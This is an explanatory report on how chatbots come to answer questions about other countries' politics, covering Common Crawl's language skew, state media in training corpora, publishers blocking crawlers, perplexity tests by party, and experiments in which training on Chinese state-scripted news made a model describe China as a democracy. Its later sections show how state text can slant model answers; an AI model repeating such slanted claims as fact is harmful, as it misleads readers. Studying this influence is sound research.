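# Using language models to learn about an unfamiliar country's politics

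## How a chatbot comes to answer a question about another country's politics

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that write text piece by piece, each time estimating which word is likely to come next. Many people now ask them about politics, including the politics of places they have never lived in. They might ask who governs Hungary, how Brazil picks its judges, or whether a Serbian minister will survive a scandal. The quality of the answer depends on the text the developers trained the model on, which responses they rewarded afterwards, and whether the chatbot searched the web.

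An outside reader is someone asking about a country whose politics they do not follow and whose languages they may not read. A citizen asking about their own country is much better placed to spot a chatbot's mistakes. When BBC journalists rated chatbot answers about the news in early 2025, one ChatGPT answer still named Rishi Sunak as British prime minister, according to Tech.co's *Study*. Voters had removed him the previous July. Nearly every adult in Britain would catch that mistake, but someone in Manila who has never followed British politics probably would not, and the sentences around it would look just as competent. A specialist would also catch smaller errors, such as listing a coalition partner that left the government last spring. An outside reader lacks both kinds of knowledge and may be unable to read the page that would settle the matter.

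Suppose someone asks a chatbot in late 2026 who controls Hungary's parliament. The correct answer is Tisza, the party of prime minister Péter Magyar, which won the April election and ended sixteen years of rule by Viktor Orbán (Visegrad Insight, *Political Economy of Péter Magyar’s Victory*, 2026). Tisza also has enough seats to change the constitution, according to *Magyar’s first 100 days in office* (2026), a commentary from OSW, a Warsaw research centre. A chatbot can reach or miss this answer in several ways.

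### Pretraining

Developers begin with pretraining, in which they run a huge quantity of text through the model and adjust it until it predicts the next word well. Much of the text comes from a web corpus, a large collection of web pages usually filtered from a public archive named Common Crawl. The model picks up facts as a by-product of learning to predict words. It keeps no copy of the texts and no table of officeholders, as the teaching cards in *Puzzled By ChatGPT?* (2026) explain, so it has nothing to look up. If most sentences about Hungary's governing party in the training text go on to name Fidesz, Orbán's party, the model will probably name Fidesz too.

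Common Crawl's software gives priority to pages on domains that many other sites link to, so a county newspaper in eastern Hungary with few incoming links is unlikely to be included. This is one reason Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024) describes the archive as neither the whole web nor a representative sample of it. Some prominent sites are also missing, because Facebook and the New York Times block the crawler from most or all of their pages. The pages that are collected are heavily skewed towards English.

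Other text is out of date. Every model has a training cutoff, the date at which its training text stops. *Claude Fable 5*, a specification page from Claude's maker, Anthropic, gives January 2026 as the cutoff for a model released on 9 June 2026. That model therefore launched with no training text about an election held two months earlier. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* date the launch of a later version, Fable 5.2, to 9 November, and Anthropic lists its cutoff as June 2026. Its training period includes the election, but only about eleven weeks of articles about Tisza's majority, compared with sixteen years of articles about Orbán's. Older models also stay in use. Anthropic issued new instructions for Claude Haiku 4.5 on the same November day, and that model has a reliable cutoff of January 2025.

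The text also reflects who wrote it and what they thought worth writing about. International news was uneven long before chatbots. Galtung and Ruge (1965), in *The Structure of Foreign News*, argued that events more easily become news when they involve elite nations, culturally close ones or something bad, and that every step from event to reader repeats this selection. In the 1,262 cuttings they gathered from four Norwegian newspapers on crises in Congo, Cuba and Cyprus, four foreign news agencies accounted for about 87% of the coverage. A 1974 article, *International News*, objected that most tests of their theory were unsatisfactory and that the theory as a whole might be impossible to disprove. The agency figure is a count, so it does not depend on the theory. A crawler that follows links adds another round of selection to coverage that editors have already narrowed.

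### Later training

Pretraining produces a model that continues text. Developers then train it to answer questions by scoring candidate replies and adjusting the model towards the kind that scores well. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes one version, which the company calls character training. It rewards replies that reflect chosen values, including giving opposing political views equal depth. The company also states this aim in a system prompt, a set of instructions it places before each conversation.

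This stage mostly affects the manner of an answer. It can make the answer cautious, fair to both sides or open about uncertainty, but it is a poor way to teach a model what happened in Budapest in April. Anthropic's test of political even-handedness gives a model a lower score if it defends one position at length and the other in a single sentence. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%, but a model could score that well and still be wrong about which party governs Hungary.

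Developers can at least have a model warn users that a fact may be outdated. Anthropic instructs a model with a June 2026 cutoff to answer questions about current officeholders, when it has no search, by giving the latest information it has, noting that this may be outdated and pointing the user to web search. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 system prompts* contain much the same rule. The warning helps an outside reader who sees it and acts on it. It is harder to know how Anthropic handles chats with search on, because its *System prompts* cover only some chats with search off.

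The developer can also add a fact to the model's instructions by hand. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) points to a line in Opus 4.6's instructions stating that Donald Trump is the current US president. Willison explains that without this line, the model would deny that Trump was president, because its training text ended too early and included a lot about his false claim to have won in 2020. Haiku 4.5's instructions include a similar note on the 2024 American election. A company will do this for the United States, but it is hard to picture one keeping such notes up to date for every parliament in the world.

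### Retrieval

Retrieval means fetching documents, usually by web search, when someone asks a question, so that the model can draw on them. It is the obvious remedy for a training cutoff, but it only helps if the model searches. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave the same 1,000 user prompts, on all sorts of subjects, to models from four companies. GPT-5.3-chat ran a search for 140 of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash for 584, Grok-4.3 for 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. Instructions explain part of the gap. When the researchers gave OpenAI's o4-mini the instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, it searched for 478 prompts, down from 634 but still more than three times as many as GPT-5.3-chat.

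Chatbots probably search the web more often for election questions than for the average prompt. In Anthropic's tests with over 600 prompts about the 2026 US midterms, Opus 4.7 searched 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 95%. But the sample prompts Anthropic published all mention 2026, which strongly suggests that the user wants recent information. The question "Who controls Hungary's parliament?" has no date, and a model trained on sixteen years of text in which Fidesz was in control may answer "Fidesz" without searching.

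If the chatbot does search, it first condenses the user's message into a short query. Amani and colleagues traced most of the words in first queries to the user's message and the earlier conversation. A question in English therefore probably becomes a query in English, although they did not study searches in other languages. The search engines behind the four chatbots returned an average of between 5 and 14 pages per query, and they favoured different sites. Reddit and YouTube dominated the results for ChatGPT and Grok but were not among Claude's leading sites. DeepSeek's results leaned on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform. So two outsiders who ask different chatbots the same question can get answers based on quite different pages.

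For Hungary, an English query might return *Hungary Politics Explained, Who Holds Power in 2026*, which Petrov (2026) wrote for American readers in the Rio Times, an English-language outlet that mainly covers Brazil and Latin America. The article describes the majority correctly, so a chatbot that relied on it would give a correct answer without using any Hungarian news source.

When a chatbot searches the web, its answer mixes the retrieved pages with what the model absorbed in training. Amani and colleagues broke answers into separate claims and checked each against the pages the search had returned. At least 15% to 20% of claims had no support in any of those pages and presumably came from training. Another language model rated the factuality of claims on a five-point scale. In ChatGPT's answers, these unsupported claims averaged 2.84, compared with 3.47 for claims that a neighbouring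 citation supported. Searching did not always improve factuality. It raised GPT-5.3-chat's score from 2.81 to 3.50 on the prompts where the model chose to search, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, which searched far more often, scored slightly lower with search (3.29) than without (3.41).

A chatbot's accuracy seems to depend more on what its search finds than on whether it searches. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports an experiment in which researchers gave models claims to judge, along with summaries of relevant articles by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site. The best set-up scored 0.90 on a measure of classification accuracy where 1 is perfect, up from 0.27 without the summaries. The gain depended on someone having already checked such claims and written up the results, which an outside reader asking about a small country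 cannot count on.

### Four kinds of question

Questions about a country's politics fail in different ways depending on what they ask for.

When chatbots get current facts wrong, such as who holds the majority or who is justice minister, the cause is usually outdated information. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, repeatedly asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions over ten weeks. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, found that some of their answers presented outdated information as current. These errors are the easiest to fix, because one good recent page is enough.

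Rules and institutions change more slowly, so old text causes fewer errors about them. During the 2024 British election, the chatbots tested in Logically Facts' *Neither facts nor function* could answer some questions about how Britain forms a government but failed on the election itself. Errors about rules more often come from applying a rule too broadly. Full Fact found several models presenting the rules of one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations, an error that an outside reader, who may not know that the rules differ, is unlikely to notice. In earlier tests on the EU election, some answers about procedure would have invalidated the vote of anyone who followed them, according to Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots responded to questions about the 2024 UK election*. Old text can also become wrong when the rules change. In July 2026, HNonline.sk's *Maďarsku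 hrozí ústavný chaos. Tisza už chystá reformu, ktorá zmení politické pravidlá*, a Slovak news report, described Tisza's plan for a more proportional electoral system in Hungary, meant to stop any one party from gaining a constitutional majority. If the plan goes through, most existing explanations of how Hungary votes will be wrong.

Whether Magyar's government is repairing Hungarian democracy is a contested judgement, with no single correct answer for a chatbot to retrieve. Carothers (2026), in *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?*, judged that it was rebuilding democracy with energy and conviction, despite occasional stumbles. Heitzer (2026), in *Ungarn*, an article for an Austrian magazine, described Magyar dismantling Orbán's system with Orbán's own methods and chasing loyalists out of office, including the head of state. A chatbot that presented either view as fact would mislead its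 users. Anthropic's instructions sensibly allow the model to withhold its opinion on such topics and fairly summarise existing positions instead, but the summary can only include positions that appear in the text the model draws on. Carothers and Heitzer differ on Magyar's methods but agree that Orbán's system was illiberal or authoritarian. Many Fidesz voters would reject that premise, and a summary based on these two articles would omit their view.

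If a user asks for a prediction, such as whether Tisza will win the next election, a search can return only polls and opinions, because the outcome isn't known yet. Without a search, the model can extrapolate from Fidesz's long record of victories, but that record would have misled anyone in early 2026. The planned electoral reform makes prediction harder, because a forecast with the right vote shares could still get the seats wrong if it assumes the old rules. The harm comes when the model states a guess as confidently as a fact, because an outside reader then has no sign that it is a guess.

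### Accuracy, balance and local sourcing

Accuracy, which many studies call factuality, is how correct the facts, dates, names and causes in an answer are. Balance is how fully the answer includes the relevant sides and actors, and how fairly it treats them. Local sourcing is how much the answer relies on reporting from inside the country. An answer can easily have one of these qualities without the others, though people often treat them as one.

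An answer can give Fidesz and Tisza equal and courteous space and still be wrong, for example if it says Fidesz has the majority. An answer can also be lopsided even though each sentence is accurate, as when it lists every official Magyar has forced out but never mentions why his supporters wanted them gone. The Rio Times explainer shows that foreign reporting can supply a correct fact. But the Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Information Map*, which records the outlets chatbots cite in ten countries, treats accuracy and pluralism separately because a correct answer may still rest on a narrow set of sources. The risks it lists include chatbots relying on international outlets in place of local journalism and passing over investigative or minority-language media.

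However, local sourcing does not guarantee the other two. The Media and Journalism Research Center chose Hungary as its test case for media capture, in which political interests control much of the press. An answer that relied only on captured outlets would use local sources but might be badly slanted.

Some of these properties are easier for an outside reader to check than others. A second search will often settle a name or a date. Balance is harder to judge, because a reader has to know that a side exists to notice that it is missing. The links that many chatbots print are an incomplete record of their sources, so a reader can only partly check whether those sources are local. Amani and colleagues found that between 14% and 53% of claims from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok drew their support from pages that the search had returned but the answer never cited.

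## What the training text contains

The companies behind the leading chatbots mostly keep their training text secret. Researchers who want to know what text about a country a model may have been trained on therefore count what is in public collections, mainly Common Crawl. Baack reports in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (2024) that more than 80% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) used to train GPT-3, the model behind the first ChatGPT, came from Common Crawl. Most other developers who describe their data also rely on filtered copies of Common Crawl.

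### Languages in the archive

Common Crawl uses software to detect the main language of each web page and publishes each language's share of pages. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026) gives the shares in the July 2026 crawl as 40.58% for English, 1.35% for Turkish, 0.70% for Persian and 0.65% for Arabic. *M-GATE* (2026), a paper on testing models in many languages, gives 1.15% for Czech and 1.10% for Indonesian, although Indonesian has roughly twenty times as many speakers. Kyrgyz has 0.013%, Tagalog 0.010% and Khmer, the language of Cambodia, 0.009%.

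*How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compares each language's share of web pages with its share of speakers, using a crawl with a slightly higher share of English pages. The last column here is the page share divided by the speaker share.

| Language | Common Crawl pages (%) | Speakers worldwide (%) | Pages ÷ speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 5.6 | 1.5 | 3.73 |
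| German | 5.7 | 1.6 | 3.56 |
| English | 42.1 | 18.5 | 2.28 |
| Russian | 6.5 | 3.1 | 2.10 |
| French | 4.4 | 3.8 | 1.16 |
| Spanish | 4.4 | 6.8 | 0.65 |
| Chinese | 5.6 | 14.3 | 0.39 |
| Arabic | 0.7 | 4.1 | 0.17 |

The crawl holds about 13 times as many pages per speaker in English as in Arabic. English has 42.1% of the pages and 18.5% of the speakers, a ratio of 2.28, while Arabic has 0.7% of the pages and 4.1% of the speakers, a ratio of 0.17. The 18.5% is so high that it must include people who learned English as a second language. The gap would be wider if only native speakers were counted.

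Persian's small share of the archive is still a lot of text. The August 2026 crawl contained 2.14 billion pages (Common Crawl, 2026), so Persian's July share would come to about 15 million pages. Mortazavi and colleagues argue that Persian is not short of text, since one cleaned collection has 72.9 billion tokens. In their view, the shortages are in labelled examples for specialist subjects and in records of which answers people prefer, which developers use in later training. Khmer, at 0.009%, would have fewer than 200,000 pages across all subjects, including politics.

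There is even less news in the smallest languages. *Infini-News* (2026) analyses a separate Common Crawl collection that contains only news. Each month, the collection gains millions of articles in each of English, Spanish, Russian, German and Italian. It gains 10,000 to a million times fewer in each of five sample languages with little text online. In some months the crawler found only one publisher in a given language, and in others it found none. For the months with none, the collection has nothing in the local language about what the government did.

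These percentages are approximate. They are shares of pages, so a two-line notice counts as much as a long investigation, and the language detector makes mistakes. *M-GATE* suggests that the detector undercounts Arabic substantially because of the language's many dialects and its script. Common Crawl has helped build a test of such detectors on web text in 109 languages (*CommonLID*, 2026). Still, W3Techs, which counts websites instead of pages, found a similar pattern in July 2026, with English at 49.6% of sites and Arabic at 0.6%.

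### How the crawler chooses pages

Common Crawl's preference for well-linked domains rests on a measure named harmonic centrality. For a domain $x$, the standard formula is

$$H(x)=\sum_{y\neq x}\frac{1}{d(y,x)}$$

where $d(y,x)$ is the number of links someone must follow to get from domain $y$ to domain $x$. A domain that links directly to $x$ adds 1, a domain two links away adds ½, and so on. Suppose 100 domains link directly to a national newspaper and another 1,000 are two links away. Its score from those is 100 + 500 = 600. A county paper with 5 direct links and 40 domains at two steps gets 25. The crawler is more likely to visit the national paper, and it also takes more pages from it.

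Baack learned how Common Crawl selects pages by interviewing its director and main crawl engineer in 2023. The software gives each page its domain's score, then raises the score of pages it has never fetched or has not fetched for a while. It draws each month's pages from a database that held 25 billion addresses in August 2023. About half the addresses in a monthly crawl have appeared in an earlier one. The director said each crawl stops at around three billion pages because going further down the ranking brings in more junk.

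The staff told Baack that they want the crawl to be diverse in language and region. The engineer considered it "reasonably representative", though neither interviewee could say how large the whole web is. The crawl tilts towards English partly because Common Crawl's machines are in the United States, and sites with several language versions tend to send them the English one. This could affect many sites. *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026), from OBDILCI, a group that studies languages online, puts the share of websites with more than one language at 15%, and at about a third among the million most visited.

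Common Crawl (2024) acknowledged that its data has "always been biased towards English content" and asked volunteers to send in sites in other languages. It later reported 266 contributions from 67 people, which added more than 4,700 addresses to the list its crawls start from. Each address can lead the crawler to others, so the crawls may gain more pages than that, but this is a small start compared with an archive of billions of pages. In June 2026, Common Crawl's head still described representing overlooked languages as a growing part of its work (Skrenta (2026), in *Q2 2026 Update*).

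### Language and country

Language shares are a poor guide to how much of a model's training text comes from inside a country. An English page about Kenya's cabinet may come from a newsroom in Nairobi, a wire desk in London or a think tank in Washington, and the detector labels them all as English. A language's share can also understate how much people write about their own country's politics. Tagalog's share is tiny, but, as *M-GATE* points out, the Philippine internet is mostly in English.

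Web addresses give some indication of where pages come from. Common Crawl groups its pages by domain ending, such as .ke for Kenya. In its 2026 figures, which run to March, European endings account for 29.70% of pages, Asian ones for 8.89%, South American ones for 2.97% and African ones for 0.61%. Africa's share has doubled since 2017, but the continent has nearly a fifth of the world's people. Another 44.95% of pages are on .com or .net domains, which anyone in any country can register, so those endings don't show where a page comes from.

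Nobody has a good count of how much of Common Crawl comes from each country. The best available figures come from researchers who start with a list of known outlets and search Common Crawl for them.

### State media in the corpus

In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) did this for state media, meaning news outlets that a national government owns, runs or heavily influences. They began with State Media Monitor, a database that grades outlets on funding, ownership and editorial control. A language model proposed a web address for each outlet's channels and newspapers, and the researchers checked the addresses by hand. They ended up with 1,183 addresses from 173 countries.

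They then collected every page at those addresses from FineWeb, a cleaned English version of Common Crawl, and from FineWeb-2, its counterpart for other languages. Developers can download both and train models on them. After the researchers dropped countries and languages with too few pages, their dataset, WORLDSTATEMEDIA, had 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages. About 79 million are in English, but FineWeb keeps copies of a page from different crawls. Without those repeats, the English total is 21 million, so the average English article appears almost four times.

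State Media Monitor sorts outlets into seven grades, which Li and colleagues merge into two. In state-controlled outlets, such as Russia's RT, a government controls the editorial line. Independent ones, such as the BBC, have state funding or management but keep editorial freedom. The table gives results for languages other than English, with Hungarian added for comparison.

| Language | Pages in FineWeb-2 | From state media (%) | Of those, state-controlled (%) |
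|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8 | 58.5 |
| Turkmen | 238,000 | 8.3 | 62.8 |
| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8 | 59.9 |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 1.2 million | 7.7 | 0.0 |
| Hausa | 570,000 | 7.0 | 2.7 |
| Khmer | 1.6 million | 6.8 | 85.1 |
| Arabic | 62 million | 5.3 | 83.3 |
| Swahili | 1.2 million | 4.7 | 7.5 |
| Hungarian | 49.9 million | 3.1 | 99.8 |

A model trained on this corpus would have little Khmer text to draw on when answering a question about Cambodian politics, and about one in seventeen of the Khmer pages would come from a state-controlled outlet. The share is probably higher among pages about politics, since the total includes all kinds of pages, such as shops and blogs. Russian and Chinese state media publish far more, but they account for only 1.0% and 0.2% of pages in their languages because there is so much other text.

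A high share of state media is not always a worry. In Nynorsk, one of Norway's two written standards, all the state media text comes from independent public broadcasters. The grade is also given to the outlet rather than to each article. Li and colleagues' printed sample articles include one about English football from a Qatari newspaper and one about a singer's new album from a South African site, and both count as state-controlled.

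The language of a page can be a misleading guide to the country it comes from, as Swahili and Hausa show. About 57,000 Swahili pages come from state media, but Kenyan and Tanzanian state outlets, all labelled "controlled", together have only about 2,500 pages in languages other than English. Most of the Swahili pages must therefore come from abroad, presumably from services such as the BBC's and Deutsche Welle's, which one state funds for audiences in another. Kenya's own state media are in the corpus almost entirely in English, with 210,000 pages, so someone looking for Kenyan state reporting in the Swahili text would mostly find foreign broadcasters. The gap is even wider for Hausa, which has about 40,000 state media pages, while Nigerian state outlets have just 323 pages outside English.

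The controlled label can also mislead. In 2025 State Media Monitor moved the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America and funds Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, from independent to controlled. This added about 9.2 million English pages to the controlled category, more than the 8.3 million from Russia. The agency also funds Radio Free Asia, which has published in Uyghur, so the controlled pages in Uyghur may include American material as well as Chinese, an important difference for someone asking about Xinjiang.

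The two sides of a conflict are also unevenly represented in English text. Russian state outlets have 8.26 million English pages in the corpus, about 52 times as many as the 160,000 from Ukrainian state outlets. Li and colleagues used a language model to extract facts about Crimea from a subset of these outlets' English articles and found ten topics. Russian outlets supplied 95% to 99% of the facts on most of them. They typically wrote that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while Ukrainian outlets wrote that Russia annexed it. Coverage in the Russian and Ukrainian languages was much closer to even. The comparison excludes private and other foreign media, which have also written a lot about Crimea in English, so it doesn't measure everything a model reads on the subject.

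### Publishers that block the crawler

WORLDSTATEMEDIA reports that controlled outlets published 39% of the English-language state media pages in FineWeb in 2013 and 93% by mid-2025. The page counts suggest that this increase does not reflect a surge in propaganda.

The first crawl in the series had 215 million English pages, of which about 0.36% came from state media (roughly 300,000 controlled pages and 470,000 independent ones). The last had 197 million English pages, of which 0.19% came from state media (roughly 350,000 controlled and 21,000 independent). Controlled pages grew by about a sixth, while independent pages fell by about 95%. The controlled share of all English pages rose only from about 0.14% to 0.18%.

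There were two jumps in between. In late 2016 the number of controlled pages more than doubled while the number of independent pages held steady. But addresses ending in .ru also grew from 0.11% of Common Crawl's pages in 2015 to 5.30% in 2017, and the share of European and Asian endings rose steeply too. Some of the growth in controlled pages may therefore have come from the crawler reaching more of the world rather than from governments publishing more.

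Li and colleagues attribute the later jump to publishers blocking the crawler. They date it to late 2024, although their crawl-by-crawl figures already show controlled outlets going from 70% to 81% between the end of 2023 and early 2024. A site can refuse a crawler by naming it in a file called robots.txt, and Common Crawl respects such requests. Baack found a growing number of rights holders doing this to keep their work out of AI training. Public broadcasters apparently did so too, while most controlled outlets did not. This explanation fits the counts well, but Li and colleagues inferred it from which pages vanished and do not report checking each outlet's robots.txt file over time.

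*Infini-News* also reports that Common Crawl's news collection shrank in 2023. The timing fits the blocking, but a change in the crawler's list of news sites could have caused the same drop.

Blocking mostly affects recent news. Articles collected before a block stay in the older crawls, and developers often combine many crawls. A model may therefore have been trained on plenty of BBC reporting from 2015 on a country but very little from 2025, even though someone asking about current politics needs the recent reporting most. A block on Common Crawl doesn't cover other crawlers. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI run their own, and a publisher may treat those differently or sell a company its archive, so the public corpus could be losing reporting that some private ones still have.

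Li and colleagues apply State Media Monitor's 2025 grades to every year back to 2013, so an outlet that lost its independence in 2020 counts as controlled throughout. When they used the 2022 grades instead, the controlled share still rose from 33% to 82%, though the 93% figure depends partly on the newer grades. The 2025 grades may already be out of date for Hungary because they date from Orbán's last full year in office. The corpus also ends before Magyar's victory.

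State media as a whole make up only 0.2% to 0.6% of the English pages in each crawl. Li and colleagues suspect that state media have more influence than this share suggests, because their articles are free to read and look authoritative. They also note that news pages would be a better basis for comparison than all pages, but they did not calculate that share. Their method counts only pages on an outlet's own site, so it misses state news agency stories reprinted by commercial portals. Countries whose state media work mainly through radio and television, such as India, barely appear.

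### Testing a model whose corpus is secret

Researchers can learn something about a model's training text even without seeing it. If they can obtain the probabilities that the model assigns to words, they can test how well it predicts a text of their choice. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text $t$ of $L$ tokens, to which the model gives the probability $P(t)$, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(t)=2^{-\frac{1}{L}\log_2 P(t)}$$

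If a model gives every token in a sentence a probability of 1/8, the sentence's perplexity is 8, the same as guessing at random among eight options for each token. If each probability is 1/32, the perplexity is 32. Low perplexity suggests that the model trained on a lot of similar text.

In *Pre-Trained Language Models Represent Some Geographic Populations Better Than Others*, Dunn, Adams and Tayyar Madabushi (2024) tested how well language models predict text from different places. They collected English tweets from near 927 airports in 130 countries and sorted them into samples of about 3,900 words. To keep the topics similar, each sample had one tweet for each of 250 common words, such as "money" or "school". They measured the perplexity of every sample under small models from two families, OPT and BLOOM.

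The OPT and BLOOM model families both predicted tweets from the United States and Britain well and tweets from South and Southeast Asia badly. OPT was trained only on English and BLOOM on 46 languages, yet their results for different places were highly correlated. Larger models in each family showed much the same pattern. Results also varied widely within some countries, especially India and Indonesia, so a model that predicts English from one Indian city well may do worse with English from another.

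These models are now old, and the largest was a small fraction of the size of a current chatbot. The test cannot separate unfamiliar language from unfamiliar facts. A high score for tweets from Pakistan could come from local phrases or from the names of local people and places. The results also don't always match where English-language text comes from. The models fit tweets from Mongolia and Argentina better than those from Australia, perhaps because the few people who tweet in English in those two countries write in a more international style. The study is good evidence that models fit some populations better than others, but weaker evidence about how much each country contributed to the training text.

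Lerner and Yvon (2026) applied the method to political texts and newer models in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*. They tested ten models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families on party manifestos, speeches in national parliaments and European Parliament proceedings, in 37 languages altogether. Models split text into tokens differently, so the study mostly used bits per character, which divides $-\log_2 P(t)$ by the number of characters. It also matched text lengths across parties, since longer passages are easier to predict.

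In most languages, how well a model predicted a text depended significantly on which party had produced it. The exceptions were mainly languages with few texts. To compare countries, Lerner and Yvon ranked five party families in each of ten languages, from 0 points for the family the model predicted worst to 4 for the one it predicted best. A model that predicted all families equally well would give each an average of 2. Social democrats averaged between 3.0 and 3.3 across the ten models, and nationalist and radical right parties between 0.4 and 0.8. Conservatives came second for nine of the ten models and narrowly first for the tenth, ahead of liberals and of parties to the left of the social democrats, so scores did not simply fall from left to right.

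Portugal's party manifestos fit this pattern. Sentences from the manifesto of Chega, a far-right party, averaged 141 bits under the largest Llama model, against 113 to 127 for the other eight parties. The parliamentary speeches fit it less well. The Socialists had the lowest figure, as expected, but Livre, on the left, and the conservative CDS had slightly higher figures than Chega.

The original models and their chat versions gave nearly identical results, with a correlation of 0.99 on the European Parliament texts. Lerner and Yvon conclude that the difference in how well the models predict parties' texts comes from pretraining and that later training hardly changes it. Parties whose texts the models predicted badly also tended to get worse translations, so an outside reader who asks a chatbot to translate a nationalist party's programme may get a less faithful version than they would for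 a social democratic one.

High perplexity can have causes other than a party's absence from the training text. A new party may use new slogans, or its speakers may have an unusual style. The test measures only how well a model predicts the party's own words, so a model trained on thousands of newspaper articles about Chega, most of them critical, could still predict the party's manifesto poorly.

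### From the archive to an answer

Developers filter Common Crawl heavily before training, so a page in the archive may never be used to train a model. According to Baack, the most popular filtered versions keep only English pages. Some then remove pages that contain words on a blocklist, while others score pages by their resemblance to a set of approved texts. For Pile-CC, a widely used version, those texts were pages whose links Reddit users had shared and upvoted at least three times, and they probably included few reports on a Cambodian by-election.

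The datasets that developers share seem to lean further towards English than the crawl does. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, English-only datasets make up 57.4% of the total volume and datasets that mix English with other languages make up another 29.8%, according to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*. Arabic-only datasets make up 0.2%, whereas 0.7% of pages in the crawl are in Arabic, although the mixed datasets may contain more Arabic.

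Counting pages cannot show that any one of them changed a model's answer, even if the developer trained on it. That page was one of billions, other pages may have contradicted it, and later training or a web search may have had more influence. To find an effect, researchers have to change the text a model is given and compare its answers. When Li and colleagues supplied a country's state media through retrieval, answers about disputed territories shifted towards that country's claims. Waight and colleagues (2026) found Chinese state-coordinated text in multilingual training corpora, then trained a model further on such text to test its effect.

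## Experiments on how state media and retrieved documents change answers

In *State media control influences large language models*, published in Nature in May 2026, Waight, Yang and colleagues tried to trace state media's path from Chinese government scripts through web corpora to the answers of commercial chatbots. They ran six studies, five about China and one about 37 other countries. Their main outcome is favourability, meaning how positively an answer describes a government, leader or institution. Favourability is separate from accuracy, since a flattering answer can be true.

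### Chinese state text in a web corpus

China suits this kind of research because its government writes some news and orders newspapers to print it, which leaves copies that researchers can trace. Waight and colleagues used two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One has 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to scripts from the Communist Party's Publicity Department or another central body. Both party and commercial newspapers printed these articles. The other collection has 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

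They looked for this text in CulturaX, a cleaned web corpus made from Common Crawl, which has 189 million documents in Chinese. For each pair of documents, they compared the five-word sequences in one with those in the other, using a measure named cosine similarity. If no sequence occurs twice in the same document, the formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{sim}(a,b)=\frac{s}{\sqrt{n_a\,n_b}}$$

where $s$ is the number of sequences the two documents share, and $n_a$ and $n_b$ are the numbers of sequences in each. Two documents with 100 sequences each, 20 of them shared, score 0.2, which was the cut-off for a match. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86% involved copying, either from each other or from a common source, and the other put it at 95%.

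The search matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. Documents about football or the weather matched at about that rate. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword.

Only 12% of the matches were on a known government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches include those of a biotech company and a machine manufacturer. Li and colleagues' figure of 0.2% for Chinese, from a different corpus, leaves out pages on sites like these. The two studies also define state text differently.

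Most of the matches, however, share passages with a scripted article rather than reprinting it, often because officials and websites repeat the same standard phrases. A company page that quotes enough party language can therefore count as a match. Waight and colleagues report 41 times as many matches as pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia, but they identified the matches by their text and the Wikipedia pages by their web addresses. When they searched for Wikipedia's text in the same way as the state's, the ratio fell to about 12.

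### Phrases that commercial models have memorised

OpenAI and Anthropic keep their training text secret, so Waight and colleagues tested whether the companies' models could complete phrases from state-coordinated media. They picked the 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished those media from the rest of CulturaX, and about as many that were typical of the rest. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and compared its continuation with the real ending.

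A phrase counted as memorised if the normalised edit distance between the model's ending and the real one was below 0.4. This distance is the number of characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. For a 20-character ending, a model could be up to seven characters off and the phrase would still count as memorised.

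The five models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases. They completed state phrases at least as often as ordinary ones, many of which were disclaimers that websites attach to reposted articles. One memorised state phrase is an instruction to be guided by Xi's thought and achieve the "Two Upholds", a party slogan about loyalty to Xi and the leadership.

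A model could learn a slogan like this from government notices without training on any scripted news. So the researchers also tested three-sentence passages chosen at random from scripted articles that many newspapers had printed, and models reproduced some of those too. The companies therefore very likely trained on at least some scripted news. But learning to recite a slogan may not change a model's answers about Xi.

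### Training a model on more state media

To find out whether state text changes answers, the researchers had to control what a model trained on. They used Llama 2 13b, a model from Meta that anyone can download and that had seen very little Chinese. They continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

- scripted news
- other news from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted articles by topic, year and length
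- ordinary CulturaX pages of similar length, without the ones that matched state-coordinated media

The researchers trained each version on 64,000 documents and saved a copy after every 6,400. They gave all the copies the same English-language training in answering questions, then tested each one with 144 prompts about China. GPT-4o compared every answer with one from a base model that had not been trained on the Chinese documents, and picked the one more favourable to the Chinese government.

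If the extra documents made no difference, each side would win about half the comparisons. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the new model won nearly 80% of comparisons when the prompts were in Chinese. This figure doesn't measure how much more favourable the answers were, but the examples suggest the change could be large. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the base model answered yes. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered no and described China as a democratic country. The version trained on other state-controlled news also answered no, but described the system as a hybrid. The version trained on ordinary pages still answered yes.

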